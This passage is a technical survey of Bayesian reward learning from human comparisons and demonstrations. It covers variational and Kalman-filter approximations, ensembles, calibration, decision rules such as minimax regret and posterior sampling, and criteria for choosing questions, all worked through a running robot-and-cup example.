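The first term favors distributions under which the user's answers were likely. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. In the cup example, the best normal distribution has mean 1.21 and standard deviation 1.58 and gives a probability of 77.7 percent, which is almost exactly right. The calculation is also fast. Wang and colleagues reduced it to under a second for a set of comparisons, whereas sampling methods can need tens of thousands of iterations.

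For demonstrations, the first term still contains Q*, so each step of the optimiser would need another planning run. Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL (Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning), trains two neural networks together to avoid this. One takes a state and returns a mean and a variance for its reward. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because one network learns to produce the belief for any state and nobody has to fit each state separately. The other network estimates Q-values. Both maximise the same objective, summed over the steps of the demonstrations:

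log [exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R)) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′))

- The first term fits the Q-values to the demonstrator's actions, using the Boltzmann model.
- The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior.
- The third connects the two networks. The expression in brackets is the reward that the Q-values imply at this step, and the term is high when the first network considers that reward probable. Without it, nothing about the demonstrations would reach the reward network, which would just return the prior.

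Chan and van der Schaar estimate that this is faster than sampling by a factor of roughly the number of samples a sampler would need. They trained AVRIL on records of intensive-care patients, and it predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the five methods they compared it with. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so this tests the predicted actions and not the belief. On a small artificial map, the reward's standard deviation was largest in the places the demonstrator hadn't visited, as it should be. (Baur and colleagues later extended the method to several kinds of feedback.)

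Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge a drawback of this shortcut, which is that AVRIL learns only one set of Q-values for the whole distribution, although each possible reward has its own. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that this makes the belief much too narrow, and finds that the belief is very sensitive to λ. If λ is too low, the belief returns to the prior, and if it is too high, the belief shrinks towards a single reward. The paper's method, QVIRL, puts a Gaussian distribution over the Q-values, including how they vary together, and derives the distribution over rewards from that.

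### A Kalman filter for a neural reward

All the methods so far go back over the old data when a new answer arrives. A Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements, keeps only a mean and a variance and corrects them once per measurement. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies this kind of filter to the weights of a neural reward model. Its method, PreferenceEKF, is named after the extended Kalman filter, which replaces a curved response model with a straight-line approximation at the current mean.

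For one unknown, the update is short. Let v be the current variance, h the slope of the response model at the current mean, and V the assumed noise in the answers:

K = v h / (h² v + V)

new mean = old mean + K × (answer − predicted probability)

new variance = v × (1 − K h)

In the cup example, v = 4, the predicted probability of "wide" is 0.5, and the slope there is 0.25. If V is 0.25, the variance of a fair coin flip, then K = 2. The answer counts as 1, so the new mean is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and the new variance is 2.

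| Method | Mean of g | Standard deviation | Probability that wide is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine grid | 1.21 | 1.59 | 77.8% |
| Laplace | 1.04 | 1.50 | 75.6% |
| Variational | 1.21 | 1.58 | 77.7% |
| Kalman, V = 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 76.0% |
| Kalman, V = 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 95.3% |

The last row uses Zhou and Biyik's noise level. Their prior is much tighter than the one here, and they repeat the straight-line step five times per answer, so the 95.3 percent doesn't carry over to their experiments. But it does show how much the result depends on V. They report that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings, and that a small V combined with a wide prior made the model overfit after a few answers.

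A filter for a whole network has to store how every pair of weights varies together. For 5,000 weights that's 25 million numbers. PreferenceEKF therefore runs the filter in a subspace, a small set of directions in which the weights may move:

1. Train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, saving copies of its weights along the way.
2. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the directions in which the saved copies differ. Zhou and Biyik keep 200.
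3. Write the weights as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the last saved copy, A holds the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers.
4. Start with a Gaussian belief over z and apply the Kalman update after each answer.

To use the belief, the agent draws values of z and converts each into a complete reward network. The method assumes that good reward functions lie along those 200 directions and that the belief has a single peak.

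Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and mazes. In each run, a program answered 60 questions using a Bradley-Terry model that made mistakes 5 to 15 percent of the time. They scored each method on the probability it assigned to the answers to 3,000 other comparisons, averaged over the course of learning. On their normalised scale, PreferenceEKF scored 0.25 higher than dropout, 0.21 higher than a Laplace approximation and 0.05 higher than an ensemble of five networks. The difference between PreferenceEKF and MCMC sampling of the network's last layer was 0.01, too small to separate from chance.

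The gain in speed was larger. When the methods chose their own questions, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, the Laplace approximation 355 and last-layer sampling 780. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, in which the other methods retrained on all earlier answers each time. But when Zhou and Biyik limited every method to the same amount of computing, those that use ordinary gradient training failed to learn the preferences at all.

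Other results were less favourable. Choosing questions by their expected information helped PreferenceEKF so little that the gain could be chance (p = 0.077). Agents trained on PreferenceEKF's rewards did about as well as those trained on the other methods' rewards. When the answers came from crowdworkers instead of a program, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a belief with one peak can't represent.

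### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and dropout are two simpler and very common ways to estimate the uncertainty of a neural reward model. For an ensemble, researchers train several networks on the same comparisons from different random starting weights and treat the spread of their outputs as the uncertainty. For dropout, they use only one network, switch off a random part of it for each prediction, and measure how much the predictions vary.

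Neither spread comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose five networks learn by maximum likelihood from the single answer "wide". A larger g always makes that answer more probable, so all five keep raising g until training stops. All five end up rating the wide route as better, while the true posterior still gives a 22 percent chance that it isn't better. How much their values of g differ depends on their starting weights and on when training stops.

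Small changes can bring an ensemble closer to a real posterior. The version in *RewardUQ* penalises each network for moving far from its random starting weights, which preserves some variety. It also pulls the average reward towards zero. Without this, two networks could predict the same preferences while one scores everything 10 points higher, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward, and that gap would add to the ensemble's measured uncertainty.

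An ensemble can do well in practice, trailing PreferenceEKF only slightly, but its size matters. In a separate test, Zhou and Biyik varied the number of networks. With five samples per method, PreferenceEKF gave the true answers a typical probability of 80 percent and the ensemble 60 percent. With a hundred, the probabilities were 77 and 73 percent. But each extra ensemble member is another network to train, while PreferenceEKF can draw any number of samples from one belief.

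### Are approximate beliefs calibrated?

A belief is calibrated if statements it gives 90 percent probability are true about 90 percent of the time. The most direct test requires knowing the true reward, so it works only in simulation. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports such a test on 100 random maps of 64 squares each, with five short demonstrations per map. For every square, each method gave a range that should contain the true reward with 90 percent probability.

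| Method | Ranges that contained the true reward |
|---|---|
| ValueWalk (sampling) | 88.8% |
| QVIRL | 90.1% |
| AVRIL | 52.1% |

AVRIL did this badly even though the researchers had tuned λ in its favour on separate maps. Similarly, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the uncertainty from a variational method was too unreliable for choosing demonstrations. QVIRL's success shows that the variational approach itself isn't the cause. The demonstrators in this test followed the Boltzmann model exactly, so the test shows only that the calculation is right when the response model is right.

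Researchers can't observe a real person's true reward, so they check how well a method predicts the person's answers. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by probability and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequencies across the groups. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, though an ensemble did better on a related measure, the Brier score. The caption to these results mentions one walking task and three random seeds, but the appendix describes pooling all 12 tasks. Calibration on answers is weaker evidence about the belief than a comparison with the true reward, because a single reward model with no posterior can also predict answers with the right frequencies. Such a model still can't signal when an option is unlike anything in its training data.

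### Reward models for language

Language models make the computation even harder, since a reward model can have billions of weights. Cercola and colleagues point out that the curvature matrix for all of them would be impossible to store, because its size grows with the square of their number. They freeze the language model and apply the Laplace approximation only to the small final part, about 512 weights, that turns the model's internal features into a score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* lists a similar construction as one of two practical options, the other being an ensemble. The paper describes this construction as especially interesting because its posterior is Gaussian, the case in which the paper's formula for a cautious reward holds in full. However, the resulting belief includes no uncertainty about the frozen features, so it won't reveal whether they miss something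 that people care about.

Other work extends the use of Bayesian inference. Laplace-LoRA applies it to small sets of extra weights throughout the network. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL's objective to language models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that takes a few examples of a preference and computes a posterior from them at test time, using a prior that has an exact formula.

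*RewardUQ* compared four approaches on models with up to 32 billion weights: two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Gaussian belief over the last layer. The Gaussian belief scored best in most settings, but an ensemble scored better on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods with frozen features did much better when the language model had already had reward training.

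All four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 on the test data, partly because the researchers had already discarded settings that were poorly calibrated on separate data. They also checked the upper and lower limits that each method put on its predictions, but their measure only penalises limits that are too narrow, so a method that always set the limits at 0 and 100 percent would get a perfect score.

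The training data can undermine calibration too. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the standard procedure records only which text annotators preferred, so a preference held with 51 percent confidence looks the same as one held with 99 percent. The paper suggests keeping the confidence levels and training with the Brier score.

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, lists posteriors over reward-model weights as one way to make training more robust. But most reward models still give a single score, and according to *RewardUQ*, researchers who measure uncertainty mostly use ensembles. Methods that use Bayes' rule usually apply it only to the last layer or a set of added weights, and keep a single estimate for the rest of the network.

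## From belief to behaviour

After one answer, the robot believes that its user is careful with probability 76.6 percent and fast with probability 23.4 percent. It still has to pick a route. The wide route would gain a careful user 2 units and cost a fast user 1, so its average advantage is

0.766 × 2 − 0.234 × 1 = 1.30

and the robot goes wide.

### Planning with the average reward

Comparing the expected rewards of two routes takes one line, but a real agent chooses among a huge number of policies, and scoring each one under thousands of sampled reward functions would take far too long. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent that wants the highest expected reward can average the reward functions and then plan once with the result.

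To see why, fix a policy π and let μ(π) be the features it produces on average, here its clearance and its time. These depend on the desk and the robot's arm, and not on what the user wants. The policy's expected total reward is therefore w · μ(π), which is linear in the weights, so the average can move inside:

E[w · μ(π)] = E[w] · μ(π)

The left side averages the policy's score over all the users the agent considers possible. The right side is the policy's score for one imaginary user with the average weights. In the cup example, those weights are 2.53 for clearance and −1.23 for time, and the wide route again scores 1.30 higher.

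The same policy also minimises the expected loss compared with the best policy for the true reward, because the best achievable score doesn't depend on which policy the agent chooses. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove a version of this result for an agent that learns from demonstrations in one environment and then acts in another, possibly with a limit on costs.

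The policy that is best on average may not be best for any particular user. Suppose there is also a middle route, with 0.8 units more clearance than the close route and 0.5 units more travel time. Relative to the close route, it is worth 1.9 to a careful user and −0.2 to a fast one. Its average value is 1.41, which is higher than the wide route's, although neither user would rank it first. An agent that acted on the most probable hypothesis would take the wide route. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean partly because beliefs learned from demonstrations typically have several peaks, and the highest peak represents such a belief poorly.

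The theorem covers an agent that must act on its current belief. If the agent can ask another question first, the calculation must also include the value of the answer.

### The hidden scale

Now multiply the fast user's weights by 10 and divide that user's β by 10. The wide route costs this user 10 units instead of 1. But only the product of β and the reward affects the answers, so their probabilities don't change and the posterior stays at 76.6 percent. The average advantage of the wide route becomes

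0.766 × 2 − 0.234 × 10 = −0.81

and the robot takes the close route. Asking for more comparisons wouldn't help it find out which version of the fast user is right.

Multiplying every reward hypothesis by the same positive constant is harmless. Ramachandran and Amir rely on this when they keep rewards small to make sampling faster and scale them up afterwards. Using different constants for different hypotheses is a problem, because the average weighs a careful user's gain against a fast user's loss, which makes sense only if both are in the same unit.

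Boutilier noted in a footnote to the 2002 paper that averaging over utility functions requires certain "calibration assumptions". A reader worried about these can treat the utilities as amounts of money. If a careful user would pay 2 euros for the wide route and a fast user would pay 1 euro to avoid it, the average has a clear meaning, as long as a euro matters equally to both. Boutilier (2003) examined when such averages give sensible decisions, and warned that the averages are sensitive to exactly how one writes each utility function.

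The table shows how much the choice of unit matters in the cup example. β changes with the weights so that each answer has the same probability in every row.

| Convention | Careful user's gain from going wide | Fast user's loss | Robot goes wide if "careful" is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as first given | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Weight vector has length 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 41% |
| Weight on clearance is 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 60% |
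| Weight on time is −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Better route is worth 1, worse route 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Before the first question, at 50 percent, the robot would take the wide route under three of the five conventions and the close route under one, and the two routes tie under the fifth. At 76.6 percent, it would take the wide route under all five.

Researchers usually deal with the scale by limiting the size of the reward. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) assumes a known maximum length for the reward vector. Ramachandran and Amir's uniform prior keeps each state's reward between −Rmax and Rmax, and Boutilier puts every utility between 0 and 1. A limit stops one hypothesis from dominating the average just because its values are very large. But the researcher has to pick the limit without any evidence from the user to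 support one choice over another.

A limit can also favour some behaviours over others. A common prior treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally probable. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the agent has seen any data. They propose limiting the values and advantages of actions instead, which gives every policy the same prior weight in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

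With that prior and a demonstrator who acts optimally, the average reward in each state the demonstrator visited is 1 for the action they took and 0 for the others. An agent that plans with this reward mostly copies the demonstrator. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the arrow actions in the new environment, so that "right" moved the agent left, and the agent still tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions. This is a reasonable result for an agent with no other information, but the agent doesn't work out where the demonstrator was going.

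Another option, used by Milani, Zhang and colleagues in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, is to keep several estimates of the user's weights and give each an equal vote on the final policy. Multiplying one estimate by 10 then doesn't change the result. But voting also ignores real differences in stakes. If the close route saves a second according to six estimates and loses a laptop according to four, the close route wins.

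### Minimax regret

Minimax regret needs no probabilities at all. The agent keeps a feasible reward set 𝓡, which contains every reward function that is still possible. For each policy, it finds the reward in the set under which that policy loses the most compared with the best alternative. It then picks the policy whose largest loss is smallest:

min_π max_{R ∈ 𝓡} [ max_π′ V(π′, R) − V(π, R) ]

V(π, R) is the expected total reward of policy π under R. In the cup example with two routes, the wide route's largest regret is 1 (if the user is fast) and the close route's is 2 (if the user is careful), so a robot that minimises its largest regret goes wide. It can do better by randomising. If it goes wide two times out of three, its expected regret is 0.67 whichever user it has. These numbers would be the same if the robot were 95 percent sure that its user was fast, but the close route would then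 have the higher average reward.

An older and more pessimistic rule, maximin, chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward instead of the lowest worst-case regret. Its weakness when the evidence consists of comparisons is that its choice can change even when no user's preferences do. If the close route's reward is zero for both users, the wide route's worst case is −1, so maximin chooses the close route. Adding 5 to all of the fast user's rewards changes none of that user's preferences, but the worst cases become 2 for the wide route and 0 for the close one, so maximin chooses the wide route. Regret compares policies under the same reward function, so the added constant cancels.

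A change of scale doesn't cancel, though. If the fast user's weights were multiplied by 10, the minimax-regret robot would go wide only one time in six. If the feasible set has no limits, as with demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli show that every policy has infinite worst-case regret. They make the same objection to the box in this setting, that it's unclear what bias it introduces.

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, built a questioning procedure around this rule. Each combination of a state and an action has its own unknown reward, with an upper and a lower bound. The agent asks questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", where b is halfway between the bounds, so each answer halves the interval. (They note that one can rephrase this as a standard gamble, which asks for a preference instead of a number.)

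To decide which reward to ask about, the agent compares the policy it currently favours with the one that could outperform it by the most, which is the best policy under the worst-case reward. It picks a state and action that one of these policies visits often and whose reward is still very uncertain. It doesn't ask about rewards that neither policy ever collects, because learning them can't reduce the regret.

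Regan and Boutilier first tested the procedure on 20 random problems, each with 10 states and 5 actions, which gave 50 unknown rewards. The agent found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, but needed the rest to prove it. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total length. A simpler strategy that always halved the widest interval reduced the total to 15.6 percent, but its policies improved more slowly because the agent learned less of what it needed to choose a policy.

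The second test was about dividing computing resources between two servers, and had 900 combinations of state and action. After about 200 questions, regret had fallen almost to zero, and the agent had asked about only 12 percent of the rewards. When maximin guided the questions instead, they covered 68 percent.

Computing the exact rule requires solving an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, which is feasible only for small problems. An approximation took under three seconds per question in the server test, and its error on random problems was well under 10 percent on average.

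A program that never made mistakes answered all these questions. A single wrong answer can remove the true reward from the feasible set, and the guarantee then no longer applies to the actual user. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. The Boltzmann model doesn't combine easily with their method, because under that model any user could give any answer. No answer would rule out a hypothesis, so the feasible set would never shrink.

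### Posterior sampling

Suppose the robot will carry many cups and can only ask the user to compare routes it has taken. If it always plans with the average reward, it takes the wide route every time. The user never compares the wide route with the close one, so the belief stays at 76.6 percent.

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids this. The agent draws one reward function at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. It therefore chooses each policy with the probability that the policy is optimal, and it experiments less as its belief becomes more certain. Dueling Posterior Sampling, the method of Novoseller and colleagues, does this with pairs:

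1. Draw two reward functions from the posterior, and with each a model of how actions change the state.
2. Compute the best policy for each draw.
3. Run both policies and ask the user which trajectory was better.
4. Update both beliefs.

In the cup example, the two draws differ 36 percent of the time, and the user then sees both routes. To get this information, the robot now takes the close route in 23.4 percent of runs, which lowers its average gain from 1.30 to 0.99. The ×10 change to the fast user's weights does not affect the robot's choices, because the draw depends only on the posterior and each user's favourite route stays the same.

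The user judges whole trajectories, so the agent has to work out which steps deserve the credit. Novoseller and colleagues count how often each trajectory visits each state and action, and let xᵢ be the difference between the two lists of counts in comparison i. They code the answer yᵢ as ½ or −½ and fit the rewards by linear regression:

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢ xᵢ, where M = λI + Σ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

The agent draws its rewards from a normal distribution around r̂, with covariance M⁻¹ times a widening factor that the proof requires.

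Novoseller and colleagues' main theorem concerns the total regret over both policies in every pair. With S states, A actions and T steps, the expected regret grows at a rate of S√(2AT log A), with probability at least 1 − δ, where the researcher can set δ. Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles the regret, so the average regret per step goes to zero. Researchers call this a no-regret guarantee, and Novoseller and colleagues believed theirs was the first for reinforcement learning from preferences.

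The proof uses the ratio of a policy's squared regret to the information that running the policy gives about the optimal policy. In the long run this ratio is at most SA/2, so the agent can have high regret only while it's learning a lot. The amount it can learn is finite because there are finitely many policies.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The user's reward for a trajectory is the sum of rewards for its steps.
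- The probability of preferring a trajectory rises in a straight line with the reward gap. With a slope of 0.2, a careful user would pick the wide route with probability 0.9 and a fast user with probability 0.3. The theorem doesn't cover the Boltzmann model's S-shaped curve.
- The errors in the answers average out to zero and aren't too extreme.
- The agent knows an upper limit on the length of the reward vector.

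The result is also only asymptotic. It describes how regret grows after the agent's model of the environment has settled, and it gives no bound for the first hundred or million steps.

The simulations were less restrictive. On three tasks, a program gave noisy answers that mostly followed the Boltzmann model. Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with an agent that saw the true numerical rewards. The best results often came from a more flexible reward model, a Gaussian process, for which Novoseller and colleagues have no complete proof.

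*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) proves a regret bound that also grows with √T, but allows S-shaped response curves and doesn't require a finite set of states. The proof assumes that the agent's class of candidate value functions contains the true one and meets a further technical condition. The bound also grows with a constant κ, which is large if the response curve is nearly flat anywhere in the range of possible reward gaps. Feng and Fu give κ as 2 for the Bradley-Terry model, but this looks like a mistake. Their definition makes κ at least the reciprocal of the curve's slope, and that reciprocal is about 22,000 at a reward gap of 10. Long trajectories can have large reward gaps, so the bound may be too loose to be useful for them in practice.

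### Which rule to use

Planning with the reward averaged over the posterior is a sensible default. It needs only one planning run, and if the posterior and the reward scale are right, no other rule does better on average for a single decision. It is a weaker choice when avoiding one bad outcome matters more than doing well on average.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 90 percent to its user being "fast", 9 percent to "careful", and 1 percent to being someone whose laptop holds the only copy of a thesis. The wide route is worse by 1 unit for the fast user, but better by 2 units for the careful user and by 50 for the thesis owner. Its average advantage is −0.90 + 0.18 + 0.50 = −0.22 units, so the robot takes the close route. Over a thousand desks, the close route comes out 220 units ahead of the wide one on average, but about ten people lose 50 units each, and the time saved goes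 to others. A robot using minimax regret would take the wide route 98 percent of the time.

If losing a thesis is that bad, 50 is too low, and averaging with any number above 72 would have sent the robot the wide way. But comparisons can't reveal the number, so someone has to choose it. When nobody can do that with confidence and a single large loss is unacceptable, minimax regret is the safer rule. It works best when the limits on the reward are firm, because the most extreme hypothesis in the set determines the decision, however improbable it is.

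A percentile rule is a compromise that maximises the reward the agent will reach with some chosen probability, such as 95 percent. It therefore ignores the least likely hypotheses, which would include the thesis hypothesis at 1 percent. Regan and Boutilier object that the rule is not fully Bayesian and does not provide a guarantee.

Posterior sampling makes sense when the agent will repeat the task many times, the user keeps answering, and mistakes do little harm. It has no advantage for a single delivery, because the robot would give up 0.30 units for information it never uses. If a mistake could damage something important, such as a laptop with a thesis on it, the robot should experiment in simulation.

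An agent can also follow one rule while it is asking questions and another afterwards. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts from existing comparisons, then uses posterior sampling to choose new pairs of policies to show the user. When the questions run out, it stops sampling and commits to the best policy for the most probable reward and environment. The paper evaluates the agent only by the regret of that final policy. Its bound on this regret holds for a finite number of episodes and shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of that number. Using the most probable reward instead of the mean makes little difference if the belief has a single, fairly symmetrical peak.

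## Choosing the next question

After one answer, the robot gives "careful" a probability of 76.6 percent, and it can ask another question before it moves. It could show two more routes, compare two speeds, or ask whether the user takes sugar. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the program chose from 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. To choose, the robot must score each question before anyone has answered it. Researchers have used several scores, which can rank the same questions in opposite orders.

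### Value of information

Chajewska and colleagues score a question by how much the answer should improve the decision:

VOI(q) = Σ_r Pr(r | q) × max_d EU(d | r) − max_d EU(d)

Here d is a decision, such as a route. EU(d) is its expected utility under the current belief, and EU(d | r) is its expected utility after the agent receives answer r.

In the cup example, both kinds of user are equally likely before the first question, and the wide route is 0.5 units better on average, so the robot would take it. If the robot asks about the two routes and the user picks the wide one, the robot still takes it. If the user picks the close one, the probability that the user is careful falls to 14.0 percent, the wide route becomes 0.58 units worse on average, and the robot switches to the close route. The user gives that answer with probability 0.425, so the question is worth 0.425 × 0.58 = 0.25 units.

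The whole algorithm is a loop:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current belief.
2. Estimate the expected loss, which is how far this strategy falls short of the user's own best strategy, averaged over all the users the agent considers possible. If the loss is below a preset threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
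4. Rule out every utility function that contradicts the answer, and go back to step 1.

The agent asks standard gamble questions about whether the utility of some outcome is at least s. Since s can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many questions about each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the agent only has to check a short list of values of s. If we vary the utility of one outcome and hold the rest at their averages, each strategy's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against that utility. The best strategy changes only where two lines cross, and the most valuable s is always at one of these crossings.

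Chajewska and colleagues tested the algorithm on decisions about prenatal testing. A woman chooses between two tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, or no test, and then decides whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. Villus sampling raises it more, but gives a more accurate answer earlier. The model had 108 outcomes. They took the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, estimated the prior from four fifths of these, and tested the algorithm on the rest.

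| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Most questions for anyone | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest utility lost | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The ranges cover mothers of different ages, and utility runs from 0 to 1. A few questions were enough for most women, although one woman lost more than 0.25 in utility under the looser threshold.

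The questions should also have been easy. People answer standard gambles most reliably when s is far from the point where they would be indifferent, and the first question was 0.41 away from that point on average. But a program, not the women themselves, answered the questions from the recorded utilities, and it made no mistakes. In step 4, a single wrong answer from a real patient could permanently rule out her true utility function.

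The hidden scale is also a problem for value of information. If we multiply the fast user's weights by 10 and divide that user's β by 10, as before, the robot prefers the close route both at the start and after either answer. The question's value therefore falls from 0.25 to zero, even though neither kind of user would answer it differently.

### Volume removal

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues chose questions for a robot by a score that doesn't involve decisions at all. Picture the belief as a heap of sand spread over the possible weights, with a total volume of 1. When answer r arrives, the agent multiplies the height of the heap at each point by the probability of r under those weights, and doesn't scale the result back up to 1. The volume that disappears is 1 − p_r, where p_r is the probability that the agent gave to answer r beforehand. Averaged over the answers, this is

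removed volume = Σ_r p_r (1 − p_r) = 1 − Σ_r p_r²

and the agent asks the question that removes the most.

Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in this. The probabilities p_r add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. With K options, the removed volume can therefore never exceed 1 − 1/K. Now let the robot show the same trajectory twice. The user has no reason to pick either copy, so under the Boltzmann model each has probability ½ whatever the weights are. The removed volume is 1 − ¼ − ¼ = ½, which is the maximum for two options. No question scores higher than this one, and yet the answer has the same probability under every hypothesis, so the belief doesn't move. (The printed proof averages the squares where the definition squares the averages, but the bound holds either way.)

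In the cup example, asking about the wide and close routes removes a volume of 0.489, while showing the close route twice removes 0.500. The criterion still worked reasonably well in earlier research. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the search, which has many local optima among the possible pairs of trajectories, so the optimiser usually stops at one more informative than the global optimum.

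Adding the answer "about equal" fixes this particular failure. With δ = 1, comparing the wide and close routes removes 0.654 of the volume, while comparing two identical routes removes 0.642. In the simulations, the extra answer greatly improved volume removal, but learning was still slower than with the alternative Bıyık and colleagues proposed.

### Information gain

That alternative uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

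H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief about the reward. It also equals a difference between two uncertainties about the answer:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about how the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the user's weights, because the user may answer the same question differently at different times.

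For the first question in the cup example, the robot predicts "wide" with probability 0.575, a prediction with an entropy of 0.98 bits. The entropy of the answer is 0.53 bits for a careful user and 0.84 for a fast user, or 0.68 on average. The information gain is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. For two identical routes, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0 and information gain ranks this question lowest, even though volume removal ranks it highest.

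Subtracting the second term also steers the agent towards questions that are easy to answer. If the agent is equally unsure about the answers to two questions, it picks the one it expects the user to answer more confidently. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second therefore scores badly. The response model's prediction of confidence accounts for the gap in reward between the options, but not for other difficulties, such as a confusing video. The agent can compute the score from a set of sampled weights, which takes about as much computation as volume removal.

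Bıyık and colleagues compared the two criteria in a study with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets. Twelve others answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, participants got 30 questions in random order, 15 from each criterion, without knowing which criterion had produced each one.

- In all three tasks, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier.
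- In the two simulated tasks, they said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart. With the real robot, the difference wasn't significant.
- At the end of the simulated tasks, they watched one trajectory based on each learned reward, and preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this test on the real robot because computing the trajectories would have taken too long.

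These results are good evidence that information gain is better than volume removal, but they don't show that it's better than asking random questions, because nobody in the study got random questions. Bıyık and colleagues did test random questions with simulated users, and information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers. The human participants had also ranked the features before they started, to help them answer consistently, which may have made them behave more like the model than most users would.

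Carefully chosen questions can also frustrate the people answering them. In another experiment, reported in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a robot that chose its questions by volume removal took about 45 seconds to generate each one, and several participants complained about the wait. According to later research cited in the same paper, the easy questions a robot asks when it uses information gain can give people the impression that it hasn't understood what they taught it.

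### Information about the best policy

Suppose the robot also doesn't know whether its user takes sugar, and considers both equally likely. The user knows the answer, so asking would provide one full bit of information, more than three times as much as asking about the routes. A robot that maximises information gain would therefore ask about sugar first, even though it only carries the cup and the answer can't affect how it does that.

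Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a score that ignores such questions. Their method, IDRL, works in three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each. These are the policies that could plausibly be optimal.
2. Among them, pick the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
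3. Ask the question whose answer carries the most information about that difference.

In one example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four moves, and two policies could be the best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only has to find out how the person feels about the apple and the corn. That takes two questions, whereas a method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

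Lindner and colleagues rejected the seemingly more direct approach of measuring information about which policy is best, because the agent would have to keep a probability for every possible policy and would use questions to distinguish policies that are almost equally good.

The table compares the scores in the cup example. In the first three rows, the robot hasn't asked anything yet. In the last row, the user has picked the wide route once, and the robot considers showing another pair of routes with the same differences in clearance and time.

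| Question | Value of information | Volume removed | Information gain | Information about the routes' difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide or close? | 0.25 units | 0.489 | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Close or close? | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Sugar or no sugar? | 0 | 0.500 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Wide or close, after one "wide" | 0 | 0.387 | 0.23 bits | 0.23 bits |

Value of information and IDRL give the same result for the sugar question. They differ in the last row, where the next answer can't change the robot's decision but still provides some information about which route is better.

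Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, while a program rated short clips of their movement. After 20 questions, a swimming robot trained with IDRL had a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 for random questions and 13.3 for questions chosen to maximize information gain about the reward. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 2.2, 15 and 17.2, respectively. Information gain did no better than random questions because it spread its questions along the whole corridor, including parts that didn't matter yet. IDRL first asked about movement near the start, then about movement farther along as the robot learned to get there.

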